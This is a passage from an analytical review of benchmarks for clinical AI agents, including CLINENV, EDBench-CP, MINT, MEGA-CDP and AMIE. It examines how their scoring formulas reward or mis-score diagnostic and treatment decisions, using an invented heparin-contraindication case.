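MINT, another benchmark that feeds the agent evidence piece by piece, measures how delaying the diagnostic question affects accuracy. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 1,035 cases in two ways. In one, the model saw the question and answer options at the start and was told to wait until it had enough information before answering. In the other, it saw the question only with the last piece of evidence. Accuracy was on average 20.1 percentage points higher with the late question than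 for the models' first answers to the early question.

The paper's headline gain of up to 62.6% is also in percentage points. It comes from one medical model, Med42-v2-70B, whose accuracy on one set of skin cases rose from 29.3% to 91.9%. In nearly every MINT case, this model answered as soon as it received the question, without any information about the patient. Its 29.3% is close to what guessing among four options would produce.

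The gain also depends on treating the first answer as final. MINT lets models revise, and on its largest set of cases GPT-5-mini went from 76.5% correct on its first answer to 94.8% on its last. It scored 95.0% when the question came late, so the early guesses had almost no effect on its final accuracy. They would have lowered its score in Safe-Psych or SDBench, where a diagnosis ends the case, but not necessarily in MedAction, which has the agent restate its best diagnosis at every turn. In a hospital, an early guess can help by prompting the right scan, but it is dangerous if it leads someone to cancel one.

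### Paying for evidence in an emergency

EDBench-CP tests both which evidence an agent chooses and when it decides to stop. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which was built from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain in MIMIC-IV. The agent starts with the triage record and the history available on arrival. It then orders examinations, ECGs, blood tests and scans one at a time, sees the US Medicare price of each, and has to give a diagnosis by the twentieth step.

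A judge model marks the diagnosis on a five-point scale with the same cut-off as SDBench's. EDBench-CP also reports the cost, the number of turns and a safety measure:

dangerous-miss rate = (time-critical cases marked 1 or 2) ÷ (all time-critical cases)

The time-critical conditions are heart attack, pulmonary embolism, a tear in the wall of the aorta, a collapsed lung and fluid pressing on the heart.

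Wu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 400 of the visits. The most accurate, Qwen3.8-27B, was right about half the time and missed 30.2% of the time-critical cases. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was slightly less accurate but had the lowest miss rate, at 24.5%, while the highest was 45.3%. Only 139 of the visits were time-critical, so the difference between the two Qwen models is about eight missed cases and could be chance.

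Four emergency physicians in China worked through the same visits. Over the 307 usable results, they averaged 2.70 out of 5 and missed 33.6% of time-critical cases, while Qwen3.8-27B averaged 3.41 and missed 24.8%. But the physicians read machine-translated American cases in an unfamiliar program, and their individual miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50%, so these results are weak evidence that the model is better at diagnosis.

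An agent can fail because it ordered the wrong tests or because it misread the right ones. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran each model with only the opening information and with the entire record. They then calculated how much of the evidence's value the agent captured when it had to choose for itself:

share captured = (score when choosing − score with opening only) ÷ (score with everything − score with opening only)

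If a model averaged 2.5 with the opening information, 3.1 when choosing its own tests and 3.5 with the whole record, it would have captured 60% of the possible gain. Most models captured between 40% and 80%. Better test choices would therefore help a good deal, but they would not fix every failure, because in 45% of the failed cases the same model also failed when it had the whole record.

The failures show that counting repeat orders is tricky because only some are wasteful. Agents that missed a heart attack had typically looked at only one of three available troponin results. Hulu-Med-30A3, a medical model, often kept going until it ran out of steps. In those cases, two thirds of its steps were repeat orders for tests that had already returned no result, most often a CT angiogram. Other agents missed embolisms because they never ordered that scan once a heart attack seemed unlikely.

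### Is more information better?

More information usually helps with diagnosis, up to a point. In AgentClinic, GPT-4 diagnosed 25% of cases with 10 interactions, 52% with 20, and slightly fewer than that with 30. Every model in EDBench-CP did better with the full record than with the tests it chose. But the most accurate agent in EDBench-CP was also the cheapest, with a median bill of $105 and four turns, and the medical models, which ran into the step limit far more often, scored no higher than general models of similar size. The amount of evidence an agent collects is therefore a poor measure of how well it chooses that evidence. These results don't show that ordering less makes an agent more accurate, because a strong model may need fewer tests.

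Coverage is a better measure because it counts only relevant facts, but it usually weights them equally. Agent A scored 88% but missed the one fact that decides the treatment. An agent that missed only the clot's location would also score 88%, yet it could treat this man safely.

Even when every fact counts equally, the score depends on how someone divided the record into facts. If the list combined the clot and its location into one fact, agent A would score six of seven, or 86%. If it listed the heparin reaction and its date separately, agent A would score seven of nine, or 78%.

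The alternative is to give each fact an explicit weight:

weighted coverage = (total weight of the facts obtained) ÷ (total weight of all relevant facts)

Suppose the heparin reaction has a weight of 7 and each of the other seven facts has a weight of 1. Agent A would score 7/14, or 50%, while the agent that missed the clot's location would score 13/14, or 93%.

A natural way to choose the weights is to remove one fact at a time and estimate how much worse the resulting decision would be for the patient. A sensible doctor who didn't know about the heparin reaction might give a dangerous drug, but one who didn't know the clot's location would still give the same drug. EDBench-CP already compares decisions with and without the whole record, and doing the same for single facts would give each one a weight.

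This method handles overlapping facts poorly. Once the scan shows a clot, removing the chest pain changes nothing, even though the chest pain was a reason to order the scan. The weights also depend on the decision. The heparin reaction has no weight in the diagnosis but a large weight in the choice of drug, so a benchmark that scores both would need two sets of weights.

Scoring with hindsight is a harder problem. Most patients with an embolism have nothing like this in their old records, so a benchmark that rewards an agent for opening them only when they turn out to matter will make the same careful habit look wasteful in nearly every other case. It would be fairer to weight the request by what it could have revealed, so that checking for past drug reactions before giving an anticoagulant earns credit every time.

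Physicians are the obvious choice to set the weights, and Safe-Psych gives some reason to expect them to agree. When both of its psychiatrists thought a note was sufficient, they agreed on the earliest sufficient section 94% of the time. But that question was fairly simple, and it is harder to say whether missing a drug reaction is 7 or 20 times as bad as missing a clot's location. A blood specialist and an emergency doctor might disagree. Researchers could instead set the weights by deleting facts and seeing which ones change a model's decision, but those weights would reflect what influences the model, which may not be what matters to the patient.

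A benchmark would avoid most of this if it kept a short list of facts the agent must not miss and reported them separately from ordinary coverage. Physicians would have to agree only on which facts belong on the list, and agent A's result would be reported as "88% coverage, one critical fact missed".

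## Comparing treatment decisions with the care on record

Agents A and B differ most in the drug they chose. CLINENV, which Lu and colleagues released in June 2026, scores such choices against recorded care. Most of its outcome scoring follows fixed rules, so readers can trace where an agent's points come from.

### Cutting a hospital stay into stages

CLINENV starts from a timeline of what the hospital logged during one stay, including test results, vital signs, drug orders and procedures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the discharge note and lists the decisions the doctors made. It then searches forward through the timeline, 20 events at a time, for the point where each decision took effect. A stage ends just before that point, and the agent has to make the decision.

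The program hides nearby entries for the same drug or procedure because they would reveal the answer. It merges any stage with fewer than ten events into a neighboring one. It also skips a drug decision if the patient was already taking the drug in that stretch of the timeline. Most stays end with a diagnosis stage, where the answers are the hospital's diagnosis codes that have some evidence in the timeline.

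One of Lu and colleagues' examples is a woman with chest pain and anemia. In the first stage, the agent must choose a procedure, and the recorded answer is an endoscopy, a camera examination of the upper gut. The team started iron tablets in the second stage and tramadol, a painkiller, for her ribs in the third.

CLINENV has 9,297 stages. Of the decisions in them, 72% are diagnoses, 21% are medications and 7% are procedures. No person checked these decisions. A language model selects the decisions and assigns them to stages, but a program copies the drug names and diagnosis codes from the hospital's tables.

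### Pairing the agent's decisions with the team's

The program compares diagnoses with diagnoses, medications with medications and procedures with procedures. If the agent submits three drugs and the team gave three, the program works out the credit for every possible pair and keeps the pairing with the highest total. The order in which the agent lists its drugs therefore makes no difference. The stage score is then

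precision = (total credit) ÷ (decisions submitted)

recall = (total credit) ÷ (decisions recorded)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 does little to balance doing too much against doing too little in CLINENV, as it normally would, because the agent learns in advance exactly how many decisions of each type to submit. The numbers of submitted and recorded decisions are therefore equal, so precision, recall and F1 all equal the average credit per decision. For example, three decisions that earn 1, 0.6 and 0 give an F1 of 0.53.

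Lu and colleagues fixed the number of items an agent must submit so that scores would reflect clinical judgment rather than guesses about the expected format. That is a sensible aim, but fixing the number also removes part of the job. An agent that has to submit one medication knows that a drug decision is due, which a doctor at the bedside would have to notice. The agent also can't lose points for adding an extra drug that the patient doesn't need.

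### Partial credit for drugs

Each medication decision has an action: start, stop, switch or adjust. If the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the decision scores zero, regardless of the drug. If the actions match, the score depends on how similar the agent's drug is to the recorded one.

CLINENV measures similarity between drugs with the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, maintained by a World Health Organization center in Oslo (WHOCC). Each drug's code runs from broad categories to narrow ones. In argatroban's code, B01AE03, B stands for blood, B01 and B01A for drugs against clots, B01AE for direct thrombin inhibitors, and the last two digits for argatroban itself. The more of the code two drugs share from the left, the more credit the agent gets.

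| Shared part of the code | Credit | Drug that would earn it if the team gave argatroban |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.0 | Argatroban |
| First five characters (B01AE) | 0.8 | Bivalirudin (B01AE06) |
| First four (B01A) | 0.6 | Heparin (B01AB01), fondaparinux (B01AX05), aspirin (B01AC06) |
| First three (B01) | 0.3 | None, because every drug in B01 is also in B01A |
| First one (B) | 0.1 | Iron tablets (B03AA07) |
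| None | 0 | Tramadol (N02AX02) |

The table assumes that the program compares whole levels of the code. Read literally, the published formula counts single characters instead. Bivalirudin would then get no credit, because its code shares six characters with argatroban's, including the zero after their last shared level, and the formula lists no credit for six.

Agent A's heparin and agent B's fondaparinux each score 0.6, although heparin could kill this patient and fondaparinux is a reasonable treatment. They score the same because both are anti-clotting drugs from a different subgroup than argatroban. Aspirin would also score 0.6, even though it is not a treatment for an embolism.

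The scoring could also rank agent A above agent B, which would be worse than a tie. Doctors in some countries use danaparoid for patients who have had this reaction to heparin, and WHOCC places it in the heparin group, as B01AB09. If the team had given danaparoid, agent A's heparin would score 0.8 and agent B's fondaparinux would still score 0.6.

The ATC classification was designed to help researchers count drug use consistently, not to compare treatment decisions. WHOCC's *Structure and principles* states that it is not strictly a therapeutic classification and that drugs with similar uses may fall into different groups. Fondaparinux is classed under "other antithrombotic agents", a group for drugs that fit nowhere else, so the distance between its code and argatroban's is a poor guide to whether one can replace the other.

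The action rule can also produce odd scores. Suppose the hospital had given this man heparin before anyone found the old summary, and then replaced it with argatroban. The recorded action would be a switch, so an agent that submitted "start argatroban" would score zero despite choosing the right drug. But an agent that raises a dose when the team lowered it keeps half its credit, although that may be the more dangerous mistake.

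### Partial credit for diagnoses

Diagnoses and procedures use codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for records and billing. The agent writes its answer in ordinary words. A search program finds the 15 closest codes, and a language model picks the best one. The program then lists that code along with every broader category above it, does the same for the recorded code, and compares the lists:

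credit = 2 × (entries on both lists) ÷ (entries on the agent's list + entries on the record's list)

Suppose the recorded code for the man's embolism is I26.99, for an embolism that is not straining the right side of the heart. This code falls under I26.9, I26, a block of lung circulation diseases and the chapter on the circulatory system, so its list has five entries, including the code itself. If the agent's answer maps to the less specific I26.9, all four of its entries match and the credit is 8/9, or 0.89. If the answer maps to I26.09, for an embolism that is straining the right side of the heart, three of its five entries match and the credit is 0.6.

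A diagnosis of heart attack (I21.9) scores 0.22 because it is in the same ICD-10 chapter as the correct diagnosis. That is generous for a mistake that could lead to the wrong treatment. SDBench's judge would probably give the same answer a 1 or 2 out of 5 and count it as wrong.

### What the models scored

Lu and colleagues tested seven models in interactive mode. The table shows five of them, with all stages weighted equally. Management stages are those with a medication or procedure decision.

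| Model | All stages (F1) | Diagnosis stages (F1) | Management stages (F1) | Medication credit | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.511 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.258 | 0.440 | 0.139 | 0.083 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.226 | 0.358 | 0.140 | 0.101 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.202 | 0.325 | 0.121 | 0.082 | 73% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.197 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 68% |

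GPT-5.4 did best overall, but it scored about three times as high on diagnosis as on management, and the other models showed a similar gap. Lu and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is far easier for these models than management.

Agents are probably worse at choosing treatments than at making diagnoses, but the size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. A wrong diagnosis often earns partial credit if it is in the right chapter of the disease classification, while a drug with the wrong action earns none. The average hospital stay has about five recorded diagnoses, many of them common long-term conditions, such as high blood pressure, that an agent can often find in the patient's history. A management stage usually has only one or two decisions, and the agent has to guess which of several reasonable options the team chose.

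In one example, the patient had severe abdominal pain from a fluid-filled cyst on an inflamed pancreas and could not eat. The agent had to start one medication. Comparing intravenous fluids with hydromorphone, a strong painkiller, gave a score of zero, although a doctor might well have ordered both.

Other research suggests that CLINENV's rules are not the only reason for the gap. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scored ten models against criteria traceable to specific passages of source text. The models usually identified the relevant abnormalities but seldom gave the recommendations that physicians had specified.

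Medication scores were the lowest of all. Lu and colleagues attribute this mainly to choosing the wrong drug, since models got the action right 53% to 73% of the time. But an agent that labeled every decision a start would get the action right more often than any model, because 79% of the recorded medication decisions are starts. GPT-5.4 scored zero on 44% of its medication decisions before the program compared the drugs. It averaged about 0.17 on the rest (0.097 ÷ 0.56), so drug choice does seem to be the larger problem.

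Agent A's 0.6 for heparin is about six times GPT-5.4's average medication credit, so a potentially fatal prescription would score unusually well on this measure.

### Later stages

GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 0.21 at the first management stage to below 0.03 by the fourth, and the other models also approached zero. CLINENV shows the agent what the team actually did before each new stage, so the agents' own earlier mistakes can't explain the decline.

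Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker reasoning as the record grows. GPT-5.4 went from about four queries per stage to more than 50, but its coverage stayed near 45%, so most of the extra queries returned nothing new. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), which tests decisions about obstetric and gynecological patients against rules from textbooks and guidelines, also found that accuracy fell as records got longer, so the decline is less likely to come only from using recorded care as the standard.

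Still, only long stays have a fourth management stage, and those patients may be harder to treat. Later decisions may also be harder to predict. Low iron is a fairly clear sign that iron tablets will be ordered, but a chart would contain much less evidence that the next order will be tramadol. Physicians' scores on the same stages would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report any.

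### Does finding more lead to better decisions?

CLINENV calculates coverage for each source of information and then averages across sources. A judge model lists the key facts each source holds and marks the ones that came up in the dialogue. An agent that gets 90% of the nurse's facts and 30% of the laboratory's has a coverage of 60%, even if the laboratory holds many more facts. GPT-5.4 had a similar gap, with 89% of the nurse's facts and 25% of the laboratory's.

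Efficiency lowers the score of an agent that asks too many questions:

efficiency = coverage ÷ max(1, queries ÷ sources)

An agent that makes six queries to three sources and reaches 60% coverage has an efficiency of 0.6 ÷ 2, or 0.30. The paper's appendix, however, says that the released program uses a different formula:

efficiency = coverage × facts ÷ (facts + queries)

With 60 key facts, the same agent would get 0.55. It isn't clear which formula produced the published figures, so they are best treated as rough. The appendix also lists only the patient, the nurse and the laboratory as sources that count toward coverage. If that list is right, agent B would get no coverage credit for opening the old discharge summary.

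Coverage and F1 were almost uncorrelated across individual stages (0.08) but strongly correlated across the seven models (0.865). These results are compatible because stronger models tend to be better at both gathering information and making decisions, which would produce the high correlation across models even if extra facts at a given stage did little to help.

Lu and colleagues take the low figure as evidence that clinical judgment, rather than access to information, limits these models. That conclusion seems too strong, because agents may ask more questions when a stage is difficult, which would hide any benefit from the answers. Coverage also counts all facts equally, but agent A went wrong because it was missing a single fact. Running the same stages in direct mode, where the agent sees everything, would be a better test.

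CLINENV also uses the record to judge testing. It calculates waste as the share of laboratory spending that went on tests the record doesn't support. In the case of the woman with anemia, GPT-5.4 requested iron studies, a normal way to check for iron deficiency, before starting iron. The hospital had no result on file, and according to the appendix, such requests count as wasted.

### ClinicalMC: recall and set overlap

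*ClinicalMC* calls each phase of a patient's illness a course. Its 5,804 English cases are adapted from published case reports and average about five courses each. Its 1,275 Chinese cases come from hospital records and average between three and four.

ClinicalMC scores test orders by recall, the share of the recorded tests that the agent ordered. Unlike VivaBench, it doesn't pair recall with precision, so extra tests don't lower the score. Agents A and B both score 100%, and so would an agent that ordered the same three tests and 27 unnecessary ones. Rubrics that reward long lists have the same weakness.

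For treatment, ClinicalMC uses set overlap, also known as intersection over union:

overlap = (treatments in both plans) ÷ (treatments in either plan)

This measure penalizes extra treatments. If the team gave argatroban and oxygen, and the agent gave argatroban, oxygen and two other drugs, the overlap is 2/4, or 50%. But a similar drug earns no partial credit. If agents A and B had both added oxygen to their anticoagulant, each would share only oxygen with the team, one treatment out of three, and they would tie again at 33%.

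Some of the recall results look strange. On the English cases, Apollo2-7B, a small medical model, scored 72.76%, while GPT-5-mini scored 28.16%. Apollo2-7B may have scored higher because it listed more tests. The instructions set no limit on the number of tests, and the paper doesn't report the length of the lists. It does report results from changing the model that plays the patient and the examiner.

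| Model playing patient and examiner | Apollo2-7B | GPT-5-mini | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.76% | 28.16% | 44.60 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 33.19% | 21.44% | 11.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat | 20.59% | 9.74% | 10.85 |

The instructions and cases stayed the same, so Apollo2-7B's lists were presumably about as long each time, and list length alone can't explain the 44.6-point gap. Most of the gap depends on the examiner program, although longer lists could still account for some of the rest, or could benefit more from a lenient examiner. The researchers describe the effect of changing the examiner as minor, which is fair for the average over all 11 measures but not for this one.

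The models' treatment scores were low throughout. The best model's first treatment plans overlapped with the reference by 13.2% on the English cases, and the best score for later courses was about 10%. One medical student who worked through 100 sampled cases scored 83% and 92% on the same two measures. The student's scores are surprisingly high for plans written from scratch, and one student is not enough to show how closely doctors would agree with the reference.

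The source records lacked initial treatment plans, so the researchers had GPT-4o write them from the diagnosis, test results and main complaint. Clinicians then reviewed the cases. These plans aren't really recorded care either, and a model that matches them is partly matching GPT-4o's output.

### Is recorded care a fair standard?

The case for using recorded care depends on four premises:

1. The doctors knew the patient and were responsible for what happened, so their decisions were usually good.
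2. The benchmark correctly represents what they decided and when.
3. The agent can find out what the doctors knew.
4. If another decision would have been just as good, the scoring gives it similar credit.

If all four hold, an agent that agrees more with the record makes better decisions. The record is also a practical source of answers. A panel of experts could not feasibly write answers for all 26,043 decisions in CLINENV, but the hospital has already made those decisions for real patients, without input from the models under test.

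Assuming that doctors decide well is reasonable on average, but a safety test matters most in the cases where they don't. Suppose the team had also missed the old discharge summary and given the man heparin. Agent A would then earn 1.0 for repeating the mistake, and agent B would earn 0.6 for avoiding it. ClinicalMC leaves out patients who died, which may remove some of the worst care. But a patient can survive a bad decision, and nobody knows how these patients would have done on treatments they didn't get.

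The benchmark can misrepresent what the doctors did, even when they were right. The medication list for the woman with anemia already includes tramadol at the first stage, but the expected answer at the third stage is to start it. The filter for drugs already in use checks only the timeline since the previous decision, which may be why it missed the earlier entry. An agent that noticed the earlier tramadol and submitted a dose adjustment would score zero.

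Records are also better at showing what doctors did than why. The team may have picked argatroban because it wears off quickly and the man might have needed an urgent procedure, in which case fondaparinux would have been a worse choice. Or they may have picked it because they knew it best, in which case the two drugs were about equally good. If the reason isn't in the files the agent can search, the agent can't take it into account, and the score is 0.6 either way. Decisions against a treatment are even harder to find. If the team considered heparin and rejected it, the record may show only that argatroban was started, and CLINENV can't give an agent credit for also rejecting heparin.

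The premise about equally good alternatives is the weakest. CLINENV bases partial credit on drug codes, so a dangerous drug and a reasonable one can get the same score. This method works better for close substitutes. GPT-5.4 gave the woman with anemia ferrous sulfate, while the team had given ferrous gluconate, another iron salt. By the formula, that choice should earn 0.8, but this is only 0.2 more than agent A earns for heparin.

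Whether an alternative treatment is good also depends on where the patient is. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a test of 32 systems on 20 complex blood disease cases, notes that treatment answers are more subjective than the main diagnosis and that American and European treatment plans differ. All of CLINENV's cases come from one Boston hospital. An agent could therefore lose points for following sound European practice, and learning the hospital's habits would raise its score without making it any better at medicine.

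Lu and colleagues reply that comparisons between models on the same cases remain valid, but this is true only if every model loses about the same number of points for reasonable choices that differ from the record. Suppose one agent matches the record on 50 of 100 decisions, makes 20 different but sound choices and gets 30 wrong. A second agent matches on 55, makes five different but sound choices and gets 40 wrong. If only matches earn points, the second agent wins by 55 to 50, although the first made 70 sound decisions and the second only 60.

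The reply is therefore more convincing for large differences than for small ones. GPT-5.4's lead over Llama-3.1-70B in diagnosis, 0.511 to 0.358, is probably real. On medications, all seven models scored between 0.070 and 0.101, and Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4. A modest difference in how often each model chose a sound alternative could reverse that order. Physicians could check this by reviewing a sample of each model's mismatches, without knowing which model made them, and counting how many they would accept.

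## Comparing steps with clinical guidelines

Recorded care gives one answer for each decision, while a clinical guideline, which an expert panel writes after reviewing the evidence, can allow several. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* that two physicians with the same patient and the same information may still decide differently because their circumstances differ. The guidelines on heparin-induced thrombocytopenia allow either argatroban or fondaparinux, so under them agent B would get full credit for a drug that earned only 0.6 under CLINENV's rules, and agent A would get no credit for heparin.

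Some benchmarks check only whether the agent took the steps a guideline requires. Others also check the order of the steps and the final action.

### Required steps

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used the simplest method, which is to check models against a list of steps that the guidelines require. Their cases were the 2,400 emergency patients in the PhysioNet dataset on four abdominal diseases. The guidelines for all four diseases call for a physical examination, preferably first. Llama 2 Chat requested one in 98% of cases, but WizardLM, a model built on Llama 2, did so in only 64%. Another Llama 2 derivative ordered a pancreatic enzyme test for just 57% of the patients with pancreatitis. The models also undertreated severe disease, for example by rarely recommending removal of part of the colon when it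 had perforated.

The researchers counted only treatments that the guidelines supported and the patient had received, so an agent lost no credit for omitting a treatment that the hospital had also omitted.

Those models are now very old, and later ones do better on similar cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) summarizes a study of emergency cases from the same hospital database, in which OpenAI models from 2024 requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures and physicians requested 38.3%.

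Newer models still identify more guideline recommendations than they follow. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a conversation generated for each of 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. In one task, the model had to identify the recommendation in the conversation. In the other, it had to supply the correct reply, which was missing. GPT-5 identified 79% of the recommendations but followed only 63%. Across eight models released up to August 2025, the share identified ranged from 71% to 90% and the share followed from 22% to 63%.

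### Turning a guideline into a path

MEGA-CDP, a benchmark released in August 2026, scores the order of steps and what each result should lead to, which a list of required steps leaves out. Chen, Jiang and colleagues built it from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines (*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, 2026). GPT-5.2 converted each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions about the patient, such as whether a lab value is above a threshold. Each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion, and each route from the first question to a conclusion is a reference path. There are 42,353 paths, with a median of six questions. GPT-5.2 then wrote a patient story to fit each path.

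The table shows a short path for the invented man. The third question asks about contraindications, which are reasons not to give a treatment.

| Reference path | Answer | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the symptoms suggest an embolism? | Yes | Asks first | Asks first |
| 2. Does the CT angiogram show a clot? | Yes | Asks second | Asks third |
| 3. Is there a contraindication to heparin? | Yes | Never asks | Asks second |
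| Final action: an anticoagulant other than heparin | | Heparin | Fondaparinux |

To compare an agent's path with the reference, a judge model (GPT-5.4 Mini) marks every possible pair of steps from 1 to 5 for how well they match. The program rescales the marks to run from 0 to 1. It then lines up the two paths from start to finish using dynamic time warping, a method that keeps both sequences in order but lets one step pair with several. It chooses the alignment with the lowest total mismatch and calculates

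pathway cost = (sum of 1 − match over all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

A perfect path has a pathway cost of 0%. Suppose the judge gives identical steps a match of 1 and all other pairs a match of 0. Agent A's first two steps match. The contraindication question matches no step, so it pairs with the scan at a cost of 1, and agent A's pathway cost is 1/3, or 33%.

Agent B took all three steps, but it checked the records before the scan. The alignment must preserve the order of the steps, so the best one has a total mismatch of 2 over three or four pairs. Agent B's average mismatch is therefore 50% or 67%, depending on how the program breaks ties. Agent B scores worse than the agent that never checked for danger, even though it checked early.

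MEGA-CDP also scores the final conclusion separately, and that score would favor agent B. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler path measure as well:

in-order share = (most reference steps matched in the right order) ÷ (all reference steps)

Both agents would get 2/3 on this one.

The order of steps sometimes matters a great deal, since a contraindication check is useless after the injection. But MEGA-CDP can also impose an order that the guideline doesn't have. When a guideline requires several criteria together, GPT-5.2 is instructed to turn them into successive questions. An agent that asks the same questions in another order is then penalized, even if the order makes no clinical difference.

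Two human raters judged which path in each of 200 pairs was closer to the reference. The pathway cost matched their judgments 90% of the time, as often as the raters agreed with each other. However, this doesn't show that the pathway cost favors safer paths, because a safer path might have been further from the reference.

### What the models scored

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 7,458 cases in two settings. Both give the agent the guideline, so they test whether it can follow the text rather than remember it. In the single-turn setting, the agent also reads the whole patient story and writes out its reasoning step by step. In the multi-turn setting, it must build its path by asking one question at a time, and the simulated patient can answer only yes or no.

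| Model | Pathway cost, single-turn | Correct, single-turn | Pathway cost, multi-turn | Correct, multi-turn | Dialogues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 75% | 56% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 63% | 67% | 24% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 65% | 65% | 29% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 41% | 76% | 64% | 27% | 95% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 42% | 67% | 68% | 35% | 99% |

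GPT-5.4 had the best single-turn paths but reached fewer correct conclusions than Qwen3-235B-A22B, so the quality of a model's path and the correctness of its conclusion are partly separate. In one multi-turn case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right conclusion even though it left out steps, jumped ahead, asked unnecessary questions and reversed the order of steps.

Average accuracy across the 16 models fell from about 65% to 25% when they had to ask the simulated patient for information, a larger drop than in the diagnostic benchmarks. The simulator may explain some of it. Each patient story contains only the facts on its reference path, so if the agent asks about anything else, the simulator must invent a plausible yes or no. An invented answer could send the agent down another branch of the guideline, where it might reach the right conclusion for the answers it received and still be marked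 wrong.

The multi-turn scores also depend on whether the agent follows the required format. GPT-5.4 failed to complete a quarter of its dialogues. If those received the maximum cost, as the weakest models' results suggest, its cost on the dialogues it completed was about 56%, roughly the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Its accuracy on them would be about 32%, still well below Claude's 46%.

Rankings also depend on the path measure. Baichuan-M3-235B, a medical model, came eleventh on multi-turn pathway cost but first on in-order share. This would be expected of a model that asks most of the right questions but also many unnecessary ones.

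### Moving through a hospital

A MEGA-CDP path covers a single clinical problem, whereas *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers a whole hospital visit, using cases from medical journals. The agent plays each member of staff in turn. As the triage nurse, it asks a few questions and picks a department. As the specialist, it takes a history and orders tests. It then reads the results and either settles on a diagnosis and treatment or sends the patient back for more tests. After each encounter, it writes a note in the record and names the next stage, so patients can take different routes.

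Four of the scores deal with this movement:

- Work completion is 1 if the agent finishes the last task and 0 if it doesn't.
- Triage precision is a judge model's mark, from 0 to 2, for the choice of department.
- Logic coherence is a mark from 0 to 10 for whether the questions, tests, diagnosis and treatment follow from one another.
- Investigation coverage is the set overlap between the agent's tests and those in the published case, so it compares the agent with recorded care rather than a guideline.

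GPT-5 completed 93% of cases, but the correct diagnosis was among its top five diagnoses in only 47%. Work completion mostly measures whether an agent can operate the simulated hospital. Some weaker models got stuck in loops and never finished.

Seed-OSS-36B scored 65% on logic coherence and GPT-5 scored 21%, an odd ranking given that Seed-OSS-36B had the right diagnosis in its top five only 18% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 scored low because its reasoning is hidden. If so, the measure is a poor way to compare models that show their reasoning with models that don't. GPT-5's test overlap was only 3%, which they attribute to the model ordering far more tests than the original doctors did.

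Agent A could score very well here because it would finish the case and its steps lead coherently from breathlessness to a scan, a clot and an anticoagulant. The heparin is more likely to lose points on a separate score for how well the treatment fits the patient, because the judge is instructed to give zero to a plan that conflicts with a contraindication. The judge would still need the old discharge summary in its copy of the case.

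### Plans that specialists rated

Specialists can compare a plan with a guideline without reducing either to a fixed sequence of steps. Google used this approach to test whether AMIE, its diagnostic system, could also manage treatment. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 three-visit scenarios. Trained actors played the patients by text chat. Between visits, the scenario supplied new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment.

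Each scenario drew on two British guidelines, one from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and one from BMJ Best Practice. AMIE and the physicians could search the same library of 627 guideline documents. After each visit, they filled in a form with their diagnoses, the guidelines they considered most applicable and a management plan. Three specialists rated each plan without knowing who had written it, and the plan's score was the median of their ratings. The table gives the share of favorable ratings, with AMIE's figures listed first.

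| Rating | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Treatments follow guidelines | 91% / 87% | 93% / 75% | 97% / 79% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |
| Applicable guidelines chosen | 91% / 87% | 92% / 94% | 91% / 92% |

AMIE and the physicians were about equally good at finding the right guideline and avoiding inappropriate tests. AMIE scored higher on turning the guideline into a plan, and the physicians did not score significantly higher on any of the 15 measures. The paper's P value of 0.014 for the four-point gap in guideline-following treatment at the first visit looks like a misprint, because a gap that small in 100 paired scenarios cannot produce a P value that low.

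The gap in precision may partly reflect how much the physicians typed, since they completed the forms by hand while AMIE generated its answers. A plan that lists only "antibiotic" is less useful than one with a drug and dose, but a doctor would normally have to fill in those details in an electronic ordering system.

The study also included RxQA, a test of 600 multiple-choice questions about medications, taken from American and British drug references. On the 318 questions that pharmacists rated harder, AMIE scored 50.6% and the physicians 41.5% without access to drug information. With access, AMIE scored 57.9% and the physicians 47.8%. The differences on the easier questions were not statistically significant.

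A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* pointed out that Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model underlying AMIE, had also drafted the questions. The direction of any bias is unclear. The researchers kept questions that Gemini got right only when it could see the drug's label. This should have lowered AMIE's score when it answered from memory and raised it when it could consult references. Pharmacists later revised the questions, which would have weakened both effects.

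Other features of the study probably favored AMIE. The physicians worked in Canada and India but had to follow British guidelines, and doctors rarely treat patients entirely by text chat. One referee also thought a physician in a sample conversation had not behaved like a real doctor, because the physician settled on rheumatoid arthritis without asking further questions.

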